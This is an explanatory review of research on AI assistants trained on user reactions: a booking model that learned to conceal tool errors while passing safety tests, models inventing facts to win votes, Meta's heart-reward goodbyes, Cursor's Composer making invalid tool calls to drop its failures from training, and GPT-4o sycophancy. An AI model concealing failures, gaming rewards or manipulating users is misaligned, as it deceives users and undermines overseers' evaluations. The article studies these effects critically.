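| Therapy, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The booking model had learned to deceive its users, but its scores were identical to the original model's. The advice model's scores had improved. Adding safety data to the therapy training made all three scores better than the original model's but left most of the harmful behaviour in place, so a company relying on these tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

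The tests don't resemble the conversations in which the models learned to misbehave. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which normally only the developer can do.

### How much did the simulation decide?

The researchers' instructions came close to inviting concealment. They told the assistant that its main goal was a great experience for users, and that users wouldn't know about an error unless it mentioned one. They also told the model that rated bookings, "The user doesn't like errors." But the original assistant had the same instructions and generally admitted the error, so the change in behaviour came from the training.

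A more serious limitation is that the booking tool always failed, so the assistant could never earn a good rating by making the booking. In a real product most bookings succeed, and training would mostly reward completing them. When Naous and colleagues trained an assistant on a simulated user's ratings, but on tasks it could get better at, it did get better. But occasional failures would still leave some incentive to deceive. The assistant sees the error message, so it could learn to behave well when the tool works and evasively when it doesn't, much as the therapy model treated 2% of its users differently.

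In response to doubts about realism, Williams and colleagues say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how common it would be. They argue that the results matter even if only a small fraction of real users give this kind of feedback. They think this is likely, because people enjoy having their opinions confirmed, give ratings before the consequences arrive and can't see everything an assistant does. They also say that repeatedly training such models and releasing them to real people would be expensive and could be unethical, so they instead cite Wen and colleagues, who found with real evaluators that training on human judgements can teach a model to make wrong answers convincing.

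This is a good reply where failures are hidden, because a user doesn't have to be gullible to be fooled by an assistant that conceals an error. It is less persuasive about steering over months, because the simulated users carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. The researchers call what they found "feedback gaming" and avoid the older term "feedback tampering" because it suggests deeper and more lasting changes to a person's preferences or values.

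Harmful behaviour also increased substantially when Williams and colleagues repeated the training with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The largest has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama model. An earlier training method that used only the best conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

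The researchers saw no significant increase in harm when exploratory runs used longer conversations, with horizons of up to 10 steps instead of one or two. They attribute this to their training method, which became unstable, and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. They may be right, but longer horizons can also penalise influence that users come to regret, and unstable runs can't show which effect would be stronger. So although the experiments are good evidence about quick deception, they tell us little about slow steering.

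### Later experiments

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each write pairs of sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts. Twenty simulated people with different personalities chose between the two versions, and the researchers trained the model on the one the majority preferred. The trained models usually won more often than their original versions. They also misbehaved more in nine of ten comparisons, for example by misdescribing products or inventing facts.

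Many of the large relative increases started from low rates. The share of Qwen's social media posts containing false information rose by 189%, from 1.7% to 4.8%. With the same training method, Llama's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that a model can learn from simulated customers how to appeal to real ones, but not that dishonesty made the difference. The share of misleading descriptions had risen only from 2.3% to 2.6%, far too little to explain a six-point advantage over an even split. And since people only chose between finished descriptions, they had no chance to come back with an easier request.

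Simulated users are also becoming more realistic. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train simulators to write messages that a judge can't distinguish from a particular person's. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) draws on reactions from 2.5 million users. Repeating the booking experiment with simulators like these would address some of the doubts about it.

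In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when users can't see whether an assistant has succeeded. Small Qwen3 models handled airline and retail customer service by day and trained each night on the conversations that had apparently pleased the customer. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, and a separate model read their reactions. Because the customers couldn't see the company's records, they often sincerely thanked the assistant after it had failed, for instance by using the wrong payment method. As a result, 80% of the conversations chosen for training were failures.

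After 30 days, the larger model trained on user reactions completed 4% of its test tasks, down from 23%. Training on reactions doesn't explain all of that decline, because models trained only on true successes also fell, to 13%. With three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% wasn't statistically significant. The difference was clearer on airline tasks, where the models trained on successes ended at 35% and those trained on reactions at 2%.

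Kongsilp's models got worse at their work, but the paper doesn't report that they learned to steer anyone. The study does support the booking experiment's assumption that customer satisfaction is a poor measure of success when the outcome is hidden. The simulated customer-service users came from an existing benchmark, so Kongsilp hadn't designed them to be easy to fool.

Another of Kongsilp's experiments is closer to steering. Simulated shoppers sometimes gave up politely, thanking the assistant for trying and saying they would look elsewhere. The model that read their reactions classified some of these farewells as successes. In three of five runs, the assistant was trained on such conversations on the first night and almost entirely stopped completing purchases. If the clinic manager wrote "never mind, thanks for your help" and a similar system counted that as approval, training would reward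 the assistant for getting people to give up.

Kongsilp reduced this error by having the reader first decide whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, the share of polite complaints and farewells that it mistook for success fell from 15.8% to 1.0%. With this change, four of five runs did nearly as well for two weeks as runs trained on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were rare, which left about two conversations a day to learn from. By day 60, those four runs had lost most of their gains, and Kongsilp could not establish why.

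## What happened when companies trained assistants on real users' reactions?

Assistants trained on real users' reactions have learned unintended ways to score well. A model at Meta began saying goodbye too often, because people tend to leave heart reactions at the end of a chat. A coding assistant asked questions to avoid writing code that users might reject. Both models moved the conversation to a point where good scores were easier to get, but neither company reported a lasting change in its users.

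### Which reactions enter training

Developers publish little about how much weight they give users' reactions in training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT improves through further training on the conversations of users who allow it. Those conversations could serve as examples to imitate, as prompts or as a source of rewards.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a normal part of how OpenAI teaches its models. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a report in *The Wall Street Journal*, says the company also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

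These paired choices can reward flattery but leave little room for steering, because the same user judges both replies at the same moment.

The training signals described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* leave more room for steering. A router sends each request to either a fast model or a slower, more careful one, and OpenAI continuously trains it on measured correctness, which replies people prefer, and when they switch models. Users who stop switching because they no longer expect a careful answer look the same in the switching data as users who are satisfied with the fast one. Training on measured correctness would work against this where someone can check the answer.

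OpenAI seems to want more of this data. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that its chief executive called for "better use of user signals" in a late 2025 memo to staff. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announces a model that "directly reflects user feedback", which could mean anything from a new reward in training to designers reading complaints. Reactions can also influence which model a company keeps. According to the LessWrong post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, OpenAI tracks hourly user retention to detect when its coding agent, Codex, has got worse.

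Other rewards usually carry more weight than users' reactions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the company behind the code editor Cursor, describes reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks. The rewards depend mainly on whether the code is correct, concise and well built, with smaller ones for style and communication. Meta's study of heart reactions is unusual in giving exact weights: 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts, or about 9% or 23% of the total.

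### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues built their reward model from a million replies by the Meta AI chatbot, 100,000 of which had received a heart. The model uses up to ten turns of conversation to estimate the chance that the latest reply will get a heart. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts correlated more strongly with whether people still used the chatbot in the second week. But people who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, so earning more hearts won't necessarily bring more people back.

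The reward model predicted hearts well. When the researchers gave ten versions of the assistant the same 10,000 prompts, the predicted rates of hearts had a 0.95 correlation with the changes in live tests. Because every version got the same prompts, this is modest evidence that the live changes came mostly from the replies and not from changes in what users asked. However, none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts.

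Han and colleagues then trained three otherwise identical versions of a large Llama model and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

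About one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28% increase means roughly 280 more hearts per million replies. That increase is far too large to be chance. The 9.7% increase only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.034). The calculation treated every prompt as independent even though many users sent several, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also ended their replies with a question about half as often as the baseline did. One answered a greeting by saying it had been nice to chat. The version with the larger weight repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish.

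A user who leaves a heart on a goodbye may be thanking the model for the whole conversation. A model that says goodbye early can therefore get hearts without having done anything to earn them. This is a kind of composition effect, but it changes the mix of moments within a conversation rather than the mix of requests.

The extra goodbyes can explain only a little of the increase in hearts. If an average reply has a 0.1% chance of a heart and a goodbye has a 0.2% chance, raising the share of goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% adds about 0.002 percentage points to the heart rate. That is roughly 7% of the 0.028-point rise, and the true share is probably lower because an abrupt farewell is less welcome than a natural one. Counting "bye" misses other ways of closing a conversation, but Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone.

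Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual conversation. The researchers sorted prompts by use, but they report only how the rate of hearts changed within each use. They could have used the same labels to check whether people began to have more of these conversations with the heart-trained versions, which would be closer to steering.

Training did not reward the model for anything a user did later, but the model could use its own reply to move the conversation to a point that scored better, such as a goodbye. No evidence suggests that people who got an early goodbye came to want one.

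Han and colleagues found the problem by reading conversations and counting words. They limited it by giving hearts little weight, and they suggest counting hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. They warn that reading conversations by hand doesn't scale and can miss subtler changes.

### Rewards for staying and coming back

A reward for continuing a conversation has the opposite effect from hearts, which favoured ending it. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe an early system at Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. The chatbot, a small model by today's standards, wrote four possible replies. A reward model scored each one by predicting how the user would react, and the app sent the reply with the highest score.

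The researchers tried three versions of the reward for thirty days, each on its own group of new users, and compared them with no reward model:

| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Still using the app on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing users back. A conversation may continue because the user is still trying to get a good answer, whereas asking for a different reply is a direct sign of dissatisfaction. In other tests that used more data, a reward model increased conversation length by up to 70%.

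Chai's experiment lasted long enough for users to change, but its results don't show whether they did. More people may have come back simply because the replies were more entertaining. Chai also asked users to rate 5% of replies, but 84% of those ratings were the maximum four stars, so average ratings had little room to rise. Chai could have tested whether users had changed by giving all the groups the same chatbot on day 31 and comparing their reactions.

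The method also limited how much the chatbot could steer people. Chai didn't retrain the chatbot, so selection could only favour replies the chatbot already produced fairly often. The reward depended on no more than the next couple of messages.

Kaon's *From Single-Turn RLHF to Temporal Preference Learning* describes a reward for companion chatbots, role-play and interactive fiction. The company argues that training should aim at "earning the next session". The reward depends on how long people read a reply, whether they keep chatting and whether they come back. This method has the longest horizon of any in this section. It meets one of the main conditions for steering, because a reply can earn credit for its effect on a later conversation.

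Kaon reports that the method increased the number of messages sent by 22.7% and the share of new users still active after seven days by 14.6%. The company calls this a representative experiment on a service with tens of millions of daily users. It gives margins of error but not the number of people in the test, its length or the comparison model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the new reward. Higher use also doesn't show that users became easier to satisfy.

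Kaon took precautions against padding. Reading time counts only if a separate quality score is high enough, and training doesn't penalise a conversation that reaches a natural end. If conversations get longer but fewer people return, the company goes back to the earlier version. But that rule wouldn't detect growing dependence on a companion chatbot, because a dependent user will probably talk longer and return more often.

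One of Kaon's methods also has the problem of changing standards. It compares two points in the same conversation and treats the one that holds the user's attention as better. In Kaon's example, a user skims a reply at turn 10 and reads slowly at turn 20. The company argues that only the quality of the replies can explain the difference, because the user, the character and the earlier conversation are the same. But by turn 20 the user has read ten more replies and may be more absorbed, or more attached to the character. The method could therefore reward the model for changing the user's mood rather than for writing a better reply. Kaon also learns from users' requests for a new version of a reply. This problem affects those comparisons less, because the two versions come at nearly the same moment.

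One of Kaon's observations counts against steering. The company reports that users tire of repeated patterns, so the same kind of reply satisfies them less over time. A chatbot rewarded when users return would have to keep finding something new, at least until habit or attachment became stronger than boredom.

### Avoiding work that might fail

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on how programmers respond to its work, including whether they keep its edits and whether they reply with a complaint. Cursor collects these reactions, updates the model, checks it on a set of tests and releases it in about five hours. Cursor still trains Composer mainly on simulated tasks, but these can't fully reproduce the programmer giving the instructions.

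In a live comparison, this extra training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied replies from users 3.13% less likely. It also taught Composer two ways to avoid bad scores.

The first involved tool calls, the commands an assistant uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, so those failures were left out of its training data. The same composition effect would raise average satisfaction in the earlier example from 0.70 to 0.90 if every hard request were dropped from the count, even though no reply had improved. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

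The other was harder to spot because it looked like good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't discourage the model from continuing to ask, and the share of replies containing edits fell steeply.

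Suppose an edit earns +1 if the programmer keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. An edit with a chance p of being kept earns 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. If p is 0.4, writing the code earns −0.2 on average and asking earns 0. A useful question might raise p to 0.8, so that the next edit earns 0.6 on average, but a pointless question also avoids the penalty. Crediting questions for the edits that follow would favour useful questions, as long as never writing the code was also penalised. In this case, training over a longer horizon could be part of the remedy.

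Like the second assistant in the clinic example, Composer moved away from work on which it might score badly. But the programmer still wanted the code. Jackson and colleagues don't report that people began to bring smaller tasks or accept worse edits, and the assistant could benefit within a single session.

They noticed the behaviour because they were tracking how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward to keep that rate stable. Tracking that rate would not catch an assistant that persuaded programmers to ask for smaller edits, because it would still edit code just as often.

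Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when real people are using it to get work done. If the reward captures what users want, they write, then a model that scores higher is a better model, and each attempt to cheat becomes a bug report. This argument is convincing for broken tool calls and endless questions, which annoy people. User feedback offers less protection against a change that users accept, because they are unlikely to report it.

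Cursor expects feedback to arrive more slowly as its agents take on longer jobs. Programmers will then judge a finished result instead of a single edit, which should make their reactions more informative. But the assistant will also make more choices before each judgement, including how much of the job to attempt.

### Learning from complaints

A user's next message contains more information than a heart or a kept edit. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two ways to learn from these messages, using WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. Unlike the work at Chai and Cursor, their research used past conversations and had no product that users could react to.

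In 26.5% of the messages, users tried again and gave feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of users' messages were attempts to get a better answer, so a long conversation is often a sign that something has gone wrong.

In one method, which the researchers call user-guided rewrites, the model revises the reply that drew the feedback and is then trained to prefer the revision. If the clinic manager objected to the reminder letter and asked again for the analysis, training would push the model towards the analysis. If the manager accepted the letter, there would be no revision to compare it with, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the suggestion. This makes the method safer than a system that counts every thank-you as a success.

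It can still miss people who give up quietly. Jin and colleagues used another model to sort the messages, and the largest category, at 40%, was new requests, which included changes of topic and substantial reformulations of the original request. A manager who gave up on the spreadsheets and asked for a letter would probably be counted as making a new request, along with everyone who got what they wanted and moved on.

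The other method summarises each user's past conversations in a short description of their preferences. The model writes 64 replies to a request, a reward model scores them using that description, and training favours the best over the worst. This works well for someone who consistently likes statistics or brief answers. But if a manager has asked only for letters since the spring, the description may list letters as a preference when the manager had given up on getting an analysis. Training would then reinforce the effects of the earlier steering, though it wouldn't reward the model for causing them.

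Both methods improved personalisation and instruction-following. Learning from rewrites raised average accuracy on mathematical reasoning from 26.5% to 31.8%, although simulated users pointed out the errors in that experiment. These tests used fixed questions, so the gains can't have come from easier requests.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of training on user feedback going wrong. The company finished releasing it on a Friday, changed its instructions late on Sunday to reduce the model's flattery, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

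Besides training on user feedback, OpenAI had changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so in general. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler conclusion from inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

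The thumbs-up reward is not the only cause in either explanation. The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, and chief executive Sam Altman said the same of the last couple of updates. So some of the sycophancy existed before the April changes.

The case shows sycophancy rather than steering, because the model flattered people without changing what they wanted. It told one user that a deliberately silly idea for a café serving soggy cereal had potential. Many of ChatGPT's most vocal users complained at once, which we wouldn't expect if the update had lowered their standards. But those users weren't representative, and people in the live trial had preferred the update.

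The rollback made it possible to test for steering, because people used the same March version before and after the flattering one. If a few days of praise had made them easier to please, they should have rated similar replies from the restored version higher than before, or lower if the praise had made them harder to please. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes this comparison. It would have been imperfect, since the exposure was short and the complaints were widely reported.

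GPT-4o's later history gives a stronger hint that users changed. When OpenAI replaced it with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some people told the company they felt they had lost a friend. According to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says* (2026), OpenAI brought GPT-4o back to calm them, then permanently retired it in February 2026, and the anger has not fully faded. Months with a warm, agreeable model may have led these users to prefer that style, or they may have always preferred it and stayed because they found it in GPT-4o.

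Even if GPT-4o did create the attachment, it made people easier to satisfy with GPT-4o but harder to satisfy with its successor. A company that regularly replaces its models might therefore lose as much from such attachments as it gains. It could also respond by making the next model more like the old one. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to goals that included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

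### Offers that set the next request

Assistants can influence the next request more directly by suggesting it. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called teaser-style phrasing. TechRadar quotes OpenAI's examples, which include replies that end with "If you want…" or "You'll never believe…".

MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait* noted that these endings had become more common around the release of GPT-5.4 that month. It suggested that OpenAI may have been preparing the model for longer conversations, or that people in tests may have asked more follow-up questions when they saw such endings, which then became more frequent. Both explanations are speculation, and OpenAI did not respond to the outlet. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.3 Instant reflects user feedback, but it has not connected that feedback to the teasers.

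An assistant's offer can steer users because accepting it takes less effort than thinking of a request. In the earlier example, half of all requests are hard, and satisfaction averages 0.70 overall and 0.9 on easy tasks. If each reply ends by offering an easy task, and 30% of users accept while the rest ask what they would have asked anyway, average satisfaction with the next reply rises to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.76 because the assistant has chosen some of its own tasks.

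Training could reward such offers in several ways. A reward for keeping people in the conversation, like Chai's, would favour them directly. A reward summed over the conversation would favour offers of tasks that the assistant does well. Even a reward based on a single reply could favour them if people like replies that end with a helpful suggestion. But Meta's training on hearts roughly halved the number of closing questions, so training on user reactions doesn't always produce more offers.

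Many offers are useful, and some lead to harder work. After a partial analysis of the missed appointments, an assistant might offer to check whether the increase came from one doctor's patients. That keeps the manager on the original question, while an offer to write a reminder letter leads away from it. To tell whether the offers steer people, a company would have to record what people originally wanted, which offers they accepted, and whether they later returned to the first task. It could also remove the offers for a random group of users and see whether they asked for different things.

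OpenAI could identify the teasers by their wording, much as Meta could count goodbyes. But a polite offer to write a letter contains no telltale wording, and the manager may welcome the offer.

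## Do people change as they use assistants, and are they then easier to satisfy?

People do change as they use assistants. They form habits in how they ask for things, grow attached to warm chatbots and become more willing to take personal problems to agreeable ones. Evidence that they become easier to satisfy is much weaker. In a four-week trial, people found warm chatbots less engaging over time, even as they grew more attached to them. Data from Anthropic and OpenAI also suggest that people take on more ambitious tasks as they gain experience and as models improve.

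A change in users counts as steering only if the assistant caused it and it makes good ratings easier to get. Most researchers who study users measure well-being, learning or habits, so their results usually give evidence about only one of these conditions.

### Habits of asking

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) studied how 7,955 people opened nearly 140,000 ChatGPT conversations in WildChat, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. They separated what each person wanted from how they asked for it. In "please write a Python program", the program is the task and "please" is part of the wording. They measured how much each new opening differed from the same person's earlier ones.

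Within about five conversations, the 2,032 regular users had settled on two to four ways of asking, and they rarely added more. But they kept bringing new kinds of task at a steady rate. After 20 conversations, an average regular user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four ways of asking, according to the researchers' fitted curves.

People also tended to keep using the wording they started with. Zhu and colleagues checked 13 words and phrases and found that people who used one in their first five conversations later used it 5.7 to 49.4 times as often as people who hadn't, depending on the word. "Please" appeared in 29% of later conversations in the first group and 2.5% in the second. But someone who is polite by nature will say "please" both early and late. The researchers tried to adjust for such differences, but they couldn't compare the same person with and without early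 use of a word. They say their data can't establish causes.

People whose early wording varied more kept using the service for longer. Perhaps experimenting helped them, or perhaps they had many uses for ChatGPT from the start. When 246 people moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, they began to vary their wording again, about as much as beginners do. So settled habits can change when a new model arrives, although these people chose to switch, perhaps because they had something new to try.

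New kinds of task did not become rarer, as they should have if ChatGPT had taught people to stick to a few easy requests. This is only mild evidence against steering, because each person's successive tasks did grow more alike, and a new task can be easier than an old one. For example, a clinic manager who moves from spreadsheets to letters and then to posters keeps bringing new tasks, even if each is easier than the last. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how hard the tasks were or how satisfied people were with the answers.

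### Asking well or asking for less

After a few months with an assistant, the clinic manager might get better results by explaining which spreadsheets to trust and what each column means. The manager might also get better results by asking only for letters. Satisfaction rises either way, but other measurements should differ:

| | Learning to ask well | Learning to ask for less |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of requests | Same or higher | Lower |
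| Success at a given task | Higher | Unchanged |
| Complaints about poor replies | Same or more | Same or fewer |

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that experienced users attempt higher-value tasks and are more likely to get successful responses. According to PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users even after Anthropic controlled for task type, model, country and use case. A shift to easier types of task therefore can't explain the gap. Experienced users might succeed more often because they make smaller requests of the same type, such as analysing one spreadsheet instead of eight, but that fits poorly with the finding that they attempt higher-value tasks.

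These figures better support the explanation that people learn to ask well. A large reservation is that Anthropic compared different people during a single week in February 2026 rather than following the same people over time. People whom Claude often failed may have given up before reaching six months of use, and those who started early may have been more skilled to begin with.

Requests can also get harder because the assistant has improved. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which people also use for office work. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But the number of active users grew more than fivefold over the same period, so many of them were new, and anyone who sends more requests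 is more likely to include a long one. Fewer than 1% of the individuals active on either ChatGPT or Codex used Codex at all, so they may not resemble ordinary ChatGPT users.

Still, the shift is large, and it runs in the opposite direction to steering. It could even hide improvements in the assistant. In the earlier example of hard and easy requests, suppose the assistant improves from 0.5 to 0.6 on the hard ones, and people respond by raising the share of hard requests from 50% to 75%. Average satisfaction then falls from 0.70 to 0.675, although no reply has got worse.

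*A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) shows that a failed conversation can look successful when the user doesn't complain. The study used language models to grade about 27,000 WildChat conversations for the user's skill, the complexity of the task and any failures. The most skilled users brought much more complex tasks than the least skilled, averaging 3.1 against 1.5 on a five-point scale, and more of their conversations contained failures (64% against 24%). But 59% of the most skilled users' failures were visible in the conversation, usually because the user pushed back, compared with only 12% of the least skilled users' failures. The rest of the least skilled users' failed conversations seemed to end well.

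So the users who look easiest to satisfy include many who haven't noticed that the assistant failed. If users became less attentive, a company that counts complaints would see fewer of them and record an improvement. But Potts and Sudhof didn't follow individuals, so they can't show that assistants make people passive. They recommend products that encourage users to question answers, and accept that this may leave people less satisfied in the moment. Training on thumbs-up ratings would tend to work against such a design.

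### Judging the same assistant again

To see whether people's standards change, researchers can give them the same chatbot for days or weeks.

At Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. A second group's received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. Several judgements changed with repeated use:

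| | Change per session | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | 0.19 |
| Its competence | +0.14 | 0.15 |
| Its usefulness | +0.14 | 0.12 |
| Depth of what people shared | +0.11 | 0.12 |
| Willingness to take its advice | +0.08 | 0.08 |
| Appropriateness of its replies | −0.001 | 0.00 |

Personalisation made little difference to most of these trends. But after the first session, people with either kind of personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than people with a non-personalised one, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Those whose chatbot used the questionnaire caught up somewhat over the week.

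Usefulness ratings rose as fast with the chatbot that had no memory, so better-informed replies can't explain the rise. People may have learned to get more out of the chatbot, or they may have started to judge it more generously. Ratings for appropriateness stayed flat, which is evidence against people becoming more generous in general. Because everyone used a chatbot and the topic changed daily, it is also unclear how much of the rise came from using the chatbot rather than from the topics or from getting used to the study.

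A longer trial had different results. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 British adults to talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made five versions of the same Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm, and randomly assigned each person to one. They made the versions using a steering vector, which adjusts a model's internal activity and is unrelated to steering users.

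After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per conversation for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cool ones, a change of three to four points each over the month. Helpfulness ratings stayed stable and were similar for both styles.

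Because people were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that an assistant's style changes how they later judge it. Their ratings of much the same behaviour also changed over time. But the change was the opposite of what steering would require, since people became harder to please with the warm style, which does best in short comparisons, and easier to please with the cool one.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences companies typically train on overestimate how much people will like warmth in the long run. Counting ratings over a longer period would therefore reduce the reward for warmth. The reward wouldn't have disappeared within the four weeks, because the warm versions still led by an average of 7.4 points. If both trends continued at the same pace, the gap would close after about 12 more conversations, but people's opinions could equally have settled by then.

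Flattery seems to follow a similar course, except that people feel more understood over time. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Every other day, three groups discussed personal problems with a chatbot that affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, while a fourth group used no chatbot. People felt increasingly understood by the affirming chatbot and, to a lesser extent, by the neutral one, although neither had memory of earlier conversations. No other rating that people gave after each session improved over time, and ratings of helpfulness, mood and certainty stayed flat or fell slightly.

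Whether people become easier to satisfy depends on what a company asks them. Over the three weeks, a reward based on how understood people felt would have grown without any change in the chatbot, while a reward based on helpfulness wouldn't have. A thumbs-up probably reflects both how understood people feel and how helpful they find the chatbot.

Average ratings can also rise because unhappy users leave. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a chatbot that coached people to be more active. Participants' opinions of the chatbot improved modestly with repeated use, but 18 participants didn't complete all six weeks. Suppose six of ten users rate an assistant 0.8 and the other four rate it 0.4, for an average of 0.64. If those four leave, the average rises to 0.8 without anyone changing their mind. Losing users costs a company money, but a training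 method that uses only the ratings of those who remain doesn't account for that loss.

### Liking it less and wanting it more

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people grew more attached to the warm versions while enjoying them less. People who used these versions were sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points out of 100. This sadness increased over the month, mostly in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend some of their own time saying goodbye to it.

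The researchers also compared how each person's liking and attachment changed over time. Both rose for 45% of people. Another 23% grew more attached while liking the chatbot less, which the researchers regard as a possible sign of dependence. One person's ratings over a month are noisy, so some people will fall into that group by chance. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cool one, about one more fell into that group.

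Using the warm versions also raised people's stated intention to seek companionship from AI by 5.8 points. Talking about emotional subjects instead of British policy debates raised it by 7.5 points. A single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. Of the randomised trials here, this one comes closest to showing a composition effect, because the chatbot changed what people expected to ask for.

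Moving people towards emotional conversations would have been a poor way to raise ratings, however. People initially rated these conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but the lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, so it would have disappeared after about 12 sessions. Over the whole month, people rated them 4.3 points less helpful. Moving people towards companionship would raise an assistant's satisfaction score at first and then lower it. If the assistant were scored on whether people come back, its score might keep rising, since people can return to something they enjoy less than they used to.

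People don't always form the habits they intend to. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to use either a companion chatbot or word games, and contacted them again four weeks after the study ended. Of the 65 people in each group who replied, 14 had kept using the chatbot for at least a few days and 40 had kept playing the word games. Six were still using the chatbot, compared with 26 still playing. Evidently, many people who try a companion chatbot at a researcher's request don't want one.

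People who choose a companion for themselves may behave differently. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on chatbot users who were surveyed twice. Those who interacted with a chatbot most intensively at first were more likely to still be using it later. Using it for companionship didn't predict who would continue, but it did predict more intensive use among those followed up. Sustained companionship use was also associated with lower well-being. Without random assignment, the survey can't show whether the chatbot lowered well-being or unhappy people turned to it more. Continued use also doesn't show that people had become easier to satisfy.

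### Less practice

People who can no longer do a task themselves may find it harder to notice when an assistant does it badly. If the clinic manager forgot how to check a total, they could give a faulty analysis the same thumbs-up as a sound one.

Experiments support the first half of this argument, that people who lean on AI get less practice. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of those who had an AI assistant said they used it mainly to get answers directly. This group's solve rate was 11 percentage points lower on the final test than on a test at the start. They also skipped 13% of the problems, while people who had the assistant but didn't use it skipped 7%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups weren't randomly assigned, but they had performed similarly at the start.

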